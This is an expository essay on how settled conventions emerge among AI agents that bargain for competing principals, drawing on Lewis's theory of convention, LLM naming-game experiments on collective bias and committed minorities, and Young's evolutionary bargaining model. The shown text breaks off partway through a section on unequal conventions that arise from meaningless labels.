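# Emergent conventions among AI agents that negotiate for competing principals

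## What is a convention between agents, and what would it mean for one to be fair?

An AI agent is a program that acts with some discretion for a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents in recent studies are language models with access to tools such as email or a calendar. Principals increasingly use agents to bargain, book, trade and share resources, and the other party is often an agent too. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly tend to develop settled ways of doing so, such as a going price, a standard set of terms or a usual way to break a tie. A settled way that nobody chose is called an emergent convention.

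A bakery owner and a van driver each have an AI assistant, and every Monday the two assistants arrange a delivery run in one of two ways. Under procedure A, the bakery's assistant names an hour and the driver's assistant fits the day's round to it. Under procedure B, the driver's assistant sends a list of free hours and the bakery's assistant picks one. For a few weeks their messages cross and some runs go unbooked. Then one procedure works twice in a row, both assistants keep using it, and by spring it is how the two businesses book deliveries. Neither the bakery owner nor the driver chose this procedure, and both may be unaware that there was a choice.

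### Conventions, norms and rules

The most influential account of such habits is the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One* (2026), a note on whether a single person can have conventions, still calls it arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis wanted to explain how conventions could exist without anyone having agreed to them. One of his examples is close to the bakery and the van. Two people must meet every week. At first they make a new appointment each time. After a few weeks of meeting at the same place and hour, one of them just says at parting that they will meet there again. Later, neither says anything, and both turn up, each confident that the other will.

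Under his first definition, a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, also requires that another regularity could have served in its place and that all this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics have attacked virtually every element of the definition, but its core is that a convention is a regularity each party follows because it expects the others to, where another regularity would also have worked. Driving on the right is a convention in this sense, but eating and sleeping are not, although they are also regularities.

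Software may not have expectations in Lewis's sense, but this matters little, because an assistant that consults its record of past bookings and chooses the procedure its counterpart is most likely to use behaves as his definition requires. The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a rival account, in which a convention is a pattern that a population reproduces largely through the weight of precedent, and reasoning has no essential role.

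A norm is a pattern that the parties also treat as required, so that breaking it draws blame or punishment. Suppose procedure A has become usual and the driver's assistant sends a list of hours instead. A is a convention if the only result is confusion and a lost run, but it has become a norm if the bakery's assistant then marks the driver as unreliable or warns other shops' assistants. Lewis thought that conventions tend to turn into norms, because a person who departs from one acts against everyone's preferences, including his own, and others reproach him for it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could keep to a convention without enforcing it.

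An explicit rule, by contrast, has an author. The booking platform might write into its terms that the customer names the hour, or the driver might instruct the assistant to accept nothing but a list. A rule can also be a convention. Americans drive on the right by law, but Lewis argued that the highway patrol makes no important difference, because a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too. An agreement can also gradually become a convention. In another of Lewis's examples, four campers agree on the direction in which each man will look for firewood. Years later they have forgotten the promise, and a newcomer who never made it has replaced one of them, but each still goes his own way so that he has the ground to himself.

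### A convention that helps both sides and favours one

The bakery's convention can be useful and uneven at once, as the table illustrates. The first figure in each cell is the weekly value to the bakery, and the second is the value to the driver.

| | Driver's assistant uses A | Driver's assistant uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery's assistant uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bakery's assistant uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

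This is a coordination game, a situation with several stable outcomes in which each party does best by matching its choice to the other's. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) when no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Both procedures are stable in this sense. With A in place, the bakery would drop from 3 to 0 if only its assistant switched, and the driver would drop from 2 to 0 if only the driver's assistant did. With B in place, the bakery would drop from 2 to 0 and the driver from 3 to 0. A driver stuck with A would prefer B, but the driver's assistant can't bring about B by acting alone.

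Each procedure is also better than having none. Without a convention, the assistants have to guess. In a standard game theory solution, each mixes its choices so that the other has no reason to favour either option. Here the bakery's assistant tries A three times in five and the driver's assistant tries it twice in five. They match in only 12 weeks out of 25, and each principal averages 1.2 a week. Even A, the worse convention for the driver, gives the driver 2 a week. Over 52 weeks, A brings the bakery 156 and the driver 104, while guessing would bring each about 62. The driver gains a good deal from A but can still object to it.

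*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) tested language models in nearly the same game, with payoffs of 10 and 7. It treated consistently settling on one agent's preferred outcome as a possible sign of dominance or bias.

The same table also allows more even arrangements. If both assistants follow one coin toss, using A on heads and B on tails, they never mismatch and each principal averages 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because that means a lost run. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light is an everyday example. Taking turns achieves the same average without the coin. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes alternation by odd and even rounds among the equilibria of the repeated game. In a related game, where the players must choose different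 options of unequal value, *The Coordination Gap* (2026) identifies alternation as the outcome that combines full efficiency with equitable access. However, alternation requires each agent to remember whose turn it is and recognise the other when they next meet. Two regular partners can do this, but it won't work in a crowd of strangers unless they replace turns with some visible feature, such as who made the request.

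Not every bargain fits this pattern. Lewis confined his account to situations in which "coincidence of interest predominates", meaning that the parties' payoffs within one outcome differ by little compared with the differences between outcomes. In the booking game, payoffs differ by 1 within a cell and by 3 between cells, the same proportion as in one of Lewis's examples. Prices are harder to fit, because Lewis's full definition requires everyone to prefer that everyone conform. If the going rate for a run is £60, the bakery would be delighted to see the driver ask for £50. Several philosophers and economists still count such regularities as conventions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making room for them takes little more than deleting that requirement. The short definition, with its expectation and its alternative, covers a going rate without any change.

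### Focal points, precedent and accident

Nothing in the table favours A over B. Even two perfectly rational assistants that knew every payoff would not know which procedure to use, because each one's best choice depends on the other's. They need something outside the table to settle on one.

One candidate is a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each party expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. When two players must each write "heads" or "tails" and win only by matching, substantial majorities write "heads", even though it is no better than "tails", as the economist Robert Sugden recounts in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. In the booking game, an assistant with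 nothing else to go on could well start with A because it comes before B. The bakery would then collect an extra point every week just because of alphabetical order.

Which option stands out depends on the agent, and agents for competing principals may run on different models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studied this problem by comparing the choices of more than 20 models, and of people, on tasks that included coordination without communication. Agents that can talk can match their choices more easily, but talking doesn't remove the conflict, since the bakery's assistant can propose A and the driver's can propose B.

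Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience: once a solution has worked, it stands out, and the parties repeat it because each expects the other to. Each repetition reinforces that expectation, so a division reached by accident in the first week can last for years.

A past success can be repeated in more than one way. Suppose that in week one both assistants used A, and the bakery's assistant happened to write first. That success fits "always use A", "whoever writes first picks the procedure" and "take turns, starting with A" equally well. The first pattern gives the bakery 3 and the driver 2 every week, while the last gives each an average of 2.5. On Lewis's account, as Sugden reads it, precedent works only because people largely agree on which analogies are natural. Drivers who meet at a crossroads might give way to whoever arrived first, whoever is on the more important road, or whoever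 is coming from the right, and Sugden notes that each practice has been the convention in some time and place. Whether the driver in the booking case ends up with 104 or 130 a year may depend only on which pattern both assistants find natural to continue.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "emergent" for behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody could deduce from any single component. This definition is slightly too strong for the booking game. Anyone with the table can work out in advance which arrangements would be stable, but the table doesn't show which of them the assistants will reach.

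Conventions outside textbook examples may not come with a payoff table. Emergence World, a simulation, followed eight small populations of agents over days and weeks. Agents in one population began calling independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another used "the ledger remembers" to warn that earlier conduct could be held against someone. According to Andrea Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, nobody had instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Baronchelli has long studied how shared vocabularies emerge in simple models, human groups and, more recently, language models. Some of this work uses naming games, in which paired players earn a reward for choosing the same name.

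### Who authorised the terms?

In *Who governs the swarm?* (26 November 2026), Baronchelli uses terms from Thomas Hobbes to discuss consent to conventions that nobody chose. In Hobbes's *Leviathan*, an actor acts on behalf of an author, who owns the action and is bound by any covenant the actor makes with the author's authority. Each booking therefore binds the bakery owner, who authorised the assistant to make it. But many thousands of such dealings also produce usual prices, stock contract terms and a common view of which offers to take seriously. Although principals authorised every one of the bargains, none authorised these conventions, which limit what any later bargain can contain.

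Markets have always worked like this too, since no shopper authorised the going price of bread. But the argument has more force for agents because, as Baronchelli observes in passing, most of their exchanges will never be seen by a person. A shopper who dislikes a price can at least see it, and then haggle or leave. The driver whose assistant has settled into procedure A sees only a calendar with bookings in it. One might say that the driver tacitly accepts the procedure by continuing to use the assistant. However, philosophers have found it hard to explain what makes a tacit agreement resemble a real one, and someone who does not know that an alternative existed can hardly be said to have agreed.

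Still, a convention can be good without having an author. Languages have no author in this sense, and they serve their speakers well. Whether a convention is acceptable must depend at least partly on its results.

### Total, division and outside cost

A convention can be tested on three things that the word "fair" tends to blur together: how much value the group gains in total, how its members divide that value, and how much people not represented in the negotiation lose.

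In the booking game, the total is 5 a week whether the assistants follow A, B or turn-taking. It falls to 2.4 if they guess, and to 0 if each insists on its own principal's favourite. This is a good reason to want some convention, but it doesn't help in choosing between A and turn-taking, since the total is the same under both.

Whether a convention divides value fairly depends on what each party's share is measured from. The surplus is the value that a deal creates over no deal, and the disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. In the table both disagreement payoffs are 0, so procedure A splits the surplus 3 to 2 in the bakery's favour. Suppose the bakery can call a second van firm at short notice, so that a failed booking leaves it with 1 instead of 0. Its gain from A is then 2, the same as the driver's. If fairness means equal gains, A is now fair, and turn-taking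 favours the driver, who gains 2.5 to the bakery's 1.5. If fairness means equal payoffs, turn-taking is still fair and A still favours the bakery. Neither standard is obviously the right one. Anyone who calls a division fair therefore has to say which standard they are using, particularly since equal gains give a higher payoff to the party that would do better without a deal.

Outside cost is the easiest to overlook, because the people who bear it do not appear in the table. In one of Lewis's examples, several contented sellers dare not agree on prices, because that would be a conspiracy in restraint of trade. Instead, they reach a tacit understanding through their responses to one another, perhaps by following a price leader. Lewis counts this as a convention. It may raise the sellers' total and divide it evenly among them while their customers pay for the entire increase. On a smaller scale,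 the driver's assistant might leave Friday mornings off every other shop's list until the bakery has answered.

### Three routes by which wealth could matter

A richer principal might do better under a convention, or influence which convention forms, in three ways. The simplest is by having a bigger budget. When two shops want the same Friday hour, the one with more money can outbid the other, even if their assistants are identical.

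A convention can also favor one side because that side has a better agent. In the booking case, a more capable assistant might realize that the first few weeks will set the precedent and press for A at once, while its counterpart treats each week as a separate task. A small edge in skill at the start would then bring a benefit every week afterwards, even if the driver later bought an equally good assistant.

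The remaining route is a better position if talks fail. An assistant should stick with A only if it is confident enough that the other will use A too. The payoffs in the table put that threshold at 40% for the bakery's assistant and 60% for the driver's. If the bakery can fall back on its second van firm, worth 1 whenever a booking fails, its assistant's threshold drops to 33%, while the driver's stays at 60%. The bakery's assistant can then stick with A on weaker evidence, because its principal loses less from a mismatch. Evolutionary models of bargaining are used to study how such differences play out across whole populations.

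The routes call for different remedies. Giving every principal the same model would remove the advantage of a better agent, but not the advantage the bakery gets from its money and second van.

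## How does a convention arise when nobody proposes it?

The bakery's assistant and the driver's assistant deal with each other every Monday, so each can learn the other's habits. In a larger market, an assistant may rarely meet the same counterpart twice, so a convention has to spread among strangers. Researchers study this with the naming game. A program picks two agents at random from a population, and each chooses a name from a fixed pool without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent adds the result to a short memory of its latest meetings, and the program draws another pair. No agent sees what the whole population is doing, and each earns points only for matching its current partner.

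### Four agents and two names

Suppose there are four agents, each of which can say one of two names, Q or M, and remembers its last three meetings. An agent with an empty memory tosses a coin to choose a name. After that, it says the name its partners used most often in the meetings it remembers. If there is a tie, it repeats the name it said last.

| Meeting | Agents | Names they say | What agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 would say next |
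|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | M, M | M, M, toss, toss |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | Q, M | M, M, M, Q |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | M, Q | M, M, M, Q |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | M, Q | M, M, M, M |

In meeting 2 the tosses differ, and each agent remembers the name the other said, so they swap names. Agent 4 now says Q, but it then meets two agents in a row that say M, and two memories of M outweigh one of Q. From the fifth meeting on, every pair matches. This outcome depended on both coins happening to land on M in meeting 1. If both had landed on Q, with the later tosses and pairings unchanged, agent 3 would have been the only one still saying M, and two more mismatches would have switched it to Q.

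Memory matters even in this small example. If each agent remembered only its latest meeting, two agents that disagreed would swap names every time, and the number of agents using each name would never change.

The classical naming game, a mathematical model that predates language models, gives each agent a list of words instead of a record of meetings. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. A speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. The lists grow at first, then begin to overlap, then shrink quite suddenly to one shared word. The number of meetings needed grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, so a population four times as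 large needs about eight times as many meetings.

De Nobili and colleagues then let small language models decide for the listener, which introduced mistakes. Let π be the chance that a listener accepts a word that is on its list, and φ the chance that it accepts one that isn't. For two competing words in a very large population, they derived that the population reaches agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. A listener that never accepts an unknown word therefore needs to recognise a shared one just over a third of the time. Randomness can help agents agree. With the randomness setting at its lowest, 150 agents running on the model Phi-3 collected more than 30 words each and never agreed. At the highest setting, they had almost cleared their lists within about 10,000 meetings, although they failed to recognise about 70% of the words they shared, slightly more than the formula allows.

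### Language models play the game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models are now well behind the best. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent chose from ten letters, remembered its last five meetings, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch.

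The prompt described a 100-round "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2. It contained the remembered rounds with their payoffs, the current score and the question of which letter Player 1 should pick to maximise its own points. It suggested no strategy and never mentioned a population. The program shuffled the letters before every choice, and the model had to answer before giving reasons, so that the wording of those reasons could not sway the answer.

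Most early meetings ended in a mismatch. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, until one became dominant. Agents running on every model except Llama 2 shared a letter by population round 15. (In the group's later papers, a population round is as many meetings as there are agents.) Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in populations of 200, and with all 26 letters in the pool. The larger populations needed about as many population rounds as the small ones.

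This speed is common but not universal. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared a wider range of models with the classical game, which took a median of 2,076 meetings to reach agreement. The models that formed a convention were 2 to 28 times as fast, but two models formed none.

### A preference that appears only with experience

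Over many runs, some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all ten carried the same reward. To find out whether the models were biased from the start, Ashery and colleagues asked them thousands of times for a first choice, with an empty memory. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 overwhelmingly picked A, and its populations then settled on A. With the ten-letter pool, which left A out, Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference, while Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did.

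The cleanest test used only Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant first-move preference between the two, yet the populations settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The Claude result is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Chance would almost never produce splits as uneven as those in the Llama runs.

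The bias towards M comes from how a model responds to its history. After one match, Llama 3.1 repeated the successful name 99.4% of the time, and after one mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time, so its second choices were still evenly divided. In the third meeting, agents that had failed with M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, M's share rose to 56%. Each agent that favours M makes M more likely to succeed for the next one, so a small bias is enough to produce a convention.

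Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but the agents are unbiased only when they have no memory. Every copy of the model has the same lopsided response to past failures, and a tester could find it by showing one copy enough different histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how each of four models responds to every possible memory of up to five meetings (1,365 memories when there are two words) and used the resulting tables to simulate whole populations.

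The eleven word pairs carried social meaning, such as "she" and "he". Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a model's initial preference, and sometimes created one where the model had none. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, at first favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical first preferences, yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

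Chance matters more in small populations, where early luck can make either word the convention, as in the four-agent example. In large populations, luck averages out and the model's tilt toward one word decides the outcome. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. If all the agents in a large market ran on one model, the choice of model could therefore determine a convention before any of them met. Neither Ashery and colleagues nor Flint and colleagues mixed different models in one population, although agents for competing principals would often run on different models.

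Whether such a predictable outcome counts as a convention depends on the definition. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose that a group of machines has a norm only if separate runs in similar conditions can end differently. A stable alternative that no run ever reaches does not count. A large population that always picks the same word fails this test, but it can still have a convention in Lewis's sense, provided the other word would also remain stable if everyone used it.

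### How many holdouts does it take?

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always said the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once agents matched on the new letter in 95% of recent meetings.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
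|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M, the letter that populations tended to choose on their own, was harder to dislodge than Q in every model except Claude. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q even without committed agents. The thresholds are approximate because each experiment had only ten runs, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory.

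Experiments with people have found that a committed minority must make up about 25% of a group to overturn a convention, and theoretical models put the threshold at 10% to 40%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compared a wider range of language models and found no common threshold for them either. With two models, the group switched conventions when 20% of agents were committed. Five models needed 30% or more, and with two others no minority tested was large enough.

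A committed agent loses points at every mismatch until the others adopt its convention. A firm with many agents in a market might accept that loss for a while to establish the terms it prefers, although agents in the naming game have no reason to do this.

### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other, but most businesses deal with a limited set of partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, exactly three fixed partners, and arranged them in eight networks. Four of the networks were open, with short chains of partners connecting all the agents and little clustering. In the other four, agents formed tighter clusters, with longer chains between distant agents. (The paper calls these networks centralised, although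 every agent has the same number of partners.) The agents chose from ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 meetings each.

| Network | Memory | Meetings until the number of letters in use settled | Matches in the final 50 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
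| Open | 5 | 482 | 91.5% |
| Open | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered | 5 | 284 | 90.6% |
| Clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

The open networks ended with close to one letter in use, especially when agents remembered only two meetings. The clustered networks kept more letters in use, and a longer memory left more letters in both kinds of network. Clustered networks with a memory of 10 settled fastest, but on different letters in different clusters. Nearly nine meetings in ten still ended in a match, because most partners belonged to the same cluster. Someone who looked only at whether individual deals went smoothly could miss that the population had no common convention.

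The agents' choices suggest why memory has opposite effects on speed in clustered and open networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared these choices with two simple rules, one that follows what partners have recently done and one that repeats whatever has earned the agent most. The first rule, which is close to the one in the four-agent example, fitted better. In a cluster, an agent that follows its partners soon fills a long memory with the same local letter and stops changing. In an open network, a long memory also holds letters that the agent's partners have since dropped, which slow the agent down.

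In all eight networks, agents that linked separate parts of the network matched less often than the others because their partners on different sides tended to use different letters. A longer memory made this worse. A wholesaler's agent that serves two towns with different customs could have the same problem.

A population can agree on a convention even when each agent has few partners. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored responses of the same four models to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on randomly wired networks. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network, although limiting each agent to four partners slowed agreement as much as twelvefold. These results probably differ from the 16-agent results mainly because random wiring produces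 few tight clusters. These populations also had only two words to choose from and much more time.

Changing which agents could meet occasionally changed which convention won. Populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four fixed partners.

A committed minority's position in the network mattered much more often. Passaro and colleagues tested networks in which a few agents had many partners and most had few. When the committed agents held the best-connected positions, a median of 3% of the population was enough to overturn a convention. It took 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. A firm that deals with everyone may therefore need far fewer committed agents than its market share would suggest.

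### Do the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer a less interesting explanation of the results in Ashery and colleagues. Language models are trained on research about coordination games, so they may recognise the set-up and reproduce its known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a name that had worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one name. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code itself favours a name that has just succeeded, which would make it trivial that models repeat that name.

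In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replied that the puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one. The textbook advice doesn't explain this. When they asked the models whether they faced one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. Rigidly keeping the first successful name would suit a game against one opponent, but in a population of strangers it would help keep different pairs on different names. A memorised script of sticking to the convention also wouldn't explain how a committed minority could overturn it, or why Llama 3.1 dropped Q unprompted.

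The controls in the original experiments exclude several simpler explanations. The program shuffled the letters, so their order on the list cannot account for the winners. The bias also appeared under two other wordings of the prompt, and with random six-character strings that the model had no initial preference between. Instruction training probably did not create the effect, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it chose evenly on the first move but favoured one string 63% of the time by the second.

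None of these controls hides the structure of the game, as Barrie and Törnberg point out, so the models may still draw on what they have read about coordination. The controls also can't remove dispositions that the agents share, since all the agents in a population are copies of one model. Models from different companies may share them too. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the histories that Gemini agents had faced to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which picked the same letter as Gemini 95% and 94% of the time. Random picks would match 10% of the time. Similar training could explain this agreement, but so could histories that point clearly to one answer.

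The source of the behaviour matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do than it does for theory, since agents that learned to coordinate from descriptions in their training data still coordinate. The objection is stronger against using these populations as models of human society, or against assuming that agents would do equally well in a situation unlike any in their training data.

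### Matching pays both sides the same

Another limit of the naming game is that it awards 100 points for a match. Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments which give agents an explicit stake cannot reveal what stakes the models bring with them. The game therefore shows how agents choose among possible conventions, but not whether they would maintain one without the reward. A mismatch also penalizes both agents equally, whichever of them departed from the usual name, whereas enforcement of a norm would single out the one that broke it.

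More importantly for competing principals, the two agents in a pair always receive equal payoffs. Agreement raises the total, but they split it equally whether they settle on M or Q, and the game has no outsiders who could lose. No agent is therefore worse off when a letter wins by accident, whereas a booking procedure that favours one side can hurt the other. These experiments show that conventions can form without a proposal, but they don't test how a convention divides value when the parties want different conventions.

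## Why can a settled division favour one side?

Suppose the bakery would pay up to £70 for a delivery run and the driver would accept anything from £50. A deal creates a surplus of £20, and the price determines how they split it. At £60 each side gains £10, while at £65 the driver gains £15 and the bakery £5. The two sides therefore have opposing interests in the going rate, unlike in the choice of a letter in the naming game.

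Economists study this problem with the Nash demand game. Each side claims a share of the surplus without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the surplus, each side gets what it claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Any division that exactly uses up the surplus can be a convention. If drivers always claim 75%, a shop's assistant does best to claim 25%, because 26% would lose the deal and 24% would give money away. Drivers who always meet claims of 25% do best to claim 75%. The same reasoning works for 50–50 or 90–10, so the reason a market has one going rate and not another must lie in how the parties learn, not in the rules of the game.

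### Young's model of bargaining

The economist H. Peyton Young offered such an explanation in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993). Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, restates the model before extending it. Two large populations, here the assistants of shops and of drivers, bargain one pair at a time, and a common record holds the latest bargains. Each round has four steps:

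1. Chance picks one assistant from each side.
2. Each assistant draws a random sample of the record. Shops' assistants sample a fraction *a* of it, and drivers' assistants a fraction *b*.
3. Each assistant treats the other side's claims in its sample as a forecast, and makes the claim with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it makes a mistaken claim instead.
4. The new bargain replaces the oldest one on the record.

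If no one makes mistakes, a record filled with one exact division perpetuates itself, because every sample shows that division. According to Agastya, the populations are certain to reach such a convention eventually if *a* and *b* are both below one half. With mistakes, no convention is permanent, because a run of mistaken claims by one side can change what the other side thinks it should claim.

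Suppose the record holds 1,000 bargains, of which shops sample 400 and drivers 200, and claims move in steps of one percentage point. The convention is 50–50, but a few drivers mistakenly claim 51%. If 8 of the 400 bargains in a shop's sample show that claim, the shop's assistant expects an average of 50 × 392/400 = 49% from claiming 50%. It could get 49% every time by claiming 49%, so eight mistakes are enough to make it lower its claim. A driver's assistant samples half as many bargains, so four such mistakes by shops are enough.

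| Shops' share | Mistakes by drivers that make a shop give way | Mistakes by shops that make a driver give way |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 60% | 7 | 5 |
| 67% | 6 | 7 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 |

The smaller number in each row is the fewest mistakes that can upset the convention. An equal split can be upset by four mistakes and 80–20 by five, but 67–33 takes six. No division takes more than six, though every division from 61–39 to 79–21 ties with 67–33 because mistakes come in whole numbers. With a record ten times as long, 67–33 would be the hardest to upset. Young proved that if mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the long run at the convention that is hardest to leave, called the stochastically stable convention.

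The general formula follows from the same comparison. Let *x* be the shops' share, *u*(*x*) the value they place on it, and *u*′(*x*) the extra value of a little more. For a small step δ, a shop gives way when mistakes make up about δ*u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*) of its sample, or *a* times that as a fraction of the whole record. For drivers, who value their share at *v*(1 − *x*), the corresponding figure is *b*δ*v*′(1 − *x*)/*v*(1 − *x*). The hardest division to leave is the one at which these two figures are equal, and the same division maximises

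*u*(*x*)^*a* × *v*(1 − *x*)^*b*.

Bargaining theorists call this the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The result holds in the limit as mistakes become very rare and the steps between claims become very small. It also assumes that each side gets nothing if they fail to agree, that neither side values an extra pound more as its share grows, and that everyone on a side has the same preferences and sample size.

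In the example, each side values every pound equally, so *u*(*x*) = *x* and *v*(1 − *x*) = 1 − *x*. The shops' share is then *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The split depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so sampling half and a quarter of the record would give the same result, although one half is just outside Agastya's condition.

Attitudes to risk can produce an equally lopsided division. Suppose both sides sample the same fraction, shops still value every pound equally, and drivers value a share at its square root. Drivers then get one-third. At 50–50, conceding a percentage point reduces the value of a deal by about 1% for a driver and 2% for a shop, so it takes about half as many mistakes to make a driver give way. Someone who needs this week's income may well have such preferences. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) cites survey evidence that people with more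 assets are less averse to risk. A poorer principal could therefore face a worse going rate even with an equally well-informed assistant.

However, this disadvantage arises only if the assistants act on their principals' caution. If every driver's assistant valued each pound equally, the model would predict an equal split. The drivers would lose a few more deals when shops made mistakes, but they would gain an extra sixth of the surplus on every ordinary run.

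### The side that reacts less gets more

In both examples, the side that reacts more readily to the other's mistakes ends up with less. Agastya changed the game so that when the two claims leave part of the surplus unclaimed, each side also collects some fraction of the remainder. Surprisingly, the side that collects more of the remainder can do worse. If shops collect half of it and drivers none, and the two sides are otherwise alike, shops get only a third of the surplus in the long run. A shop that lowers its claim by a point can hope to recover half of that point, so it has less reason to hold out against a driver's mistaken high claim.

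Anticipation is a more reliable skill, but it is not decisive. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998) studied agents that predict how the other side will respond to the record of past bargains, then make the best claim against that response. These agents had an advantage in some cases, but when everyone was equally informed about past bargains, the long-run division was the same as without them.

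A group's least-informed members can worsen the terms for everyone in it. In *Bargaining and social structure*, Gallo (2011) replaced the common record with two networks, so that buyers learn about past deals only from other buyers and sellers only from other sellers. Young's formula still holds, but it now uses the sample sizes of the least-informed buyers and the least-informed sellers. They give way first, and in the long run everyone on their side gets the same reduced share. If this carried over to the delivery market, a few drivers whose assistants kept poor records could lower the going rate for all drivers.

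Gallo compared the theory with prices at New York's Fulton fish market, where Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. Sociologists have found that Asian immigrants form very dense social networks, which would spread news of prices quickly. The price gap appeared only after a few hours, and prices became more uniform over time within the Asian group but not the white group. Both patterns fit the theory, although sellers might also have been learning which buyers bargained hardest.

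Having a better alternative to a deal usually helps a side, but not always. In *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, Sawa (2020) assumed that each side must give up an outside option before bargaining and minds losses more than it values equal gains. A side with a much better option than its opponent gets more than half the surplus, but one whose option is only slightly better can get less than half, because it fears ending up with neither the option nor the deal. The bakery does not have this fear, since it can still call the second van firm after talks fail.

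### Unequal conventions from meaningless labels

In the cases so far, the two sides had different information, preferences or alternatives. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, removed all these differences and still found unequal conventions. They simulated 100 agents, half labelled dark and half light, that could each claim 30%, 50% or 70% of the amount being divided. Each agent remembered what dark and light opponents had claimed, and chose the best reply to the past claims of opponents with the same label as its current one. There was a 20% chance that it chose at random instead.

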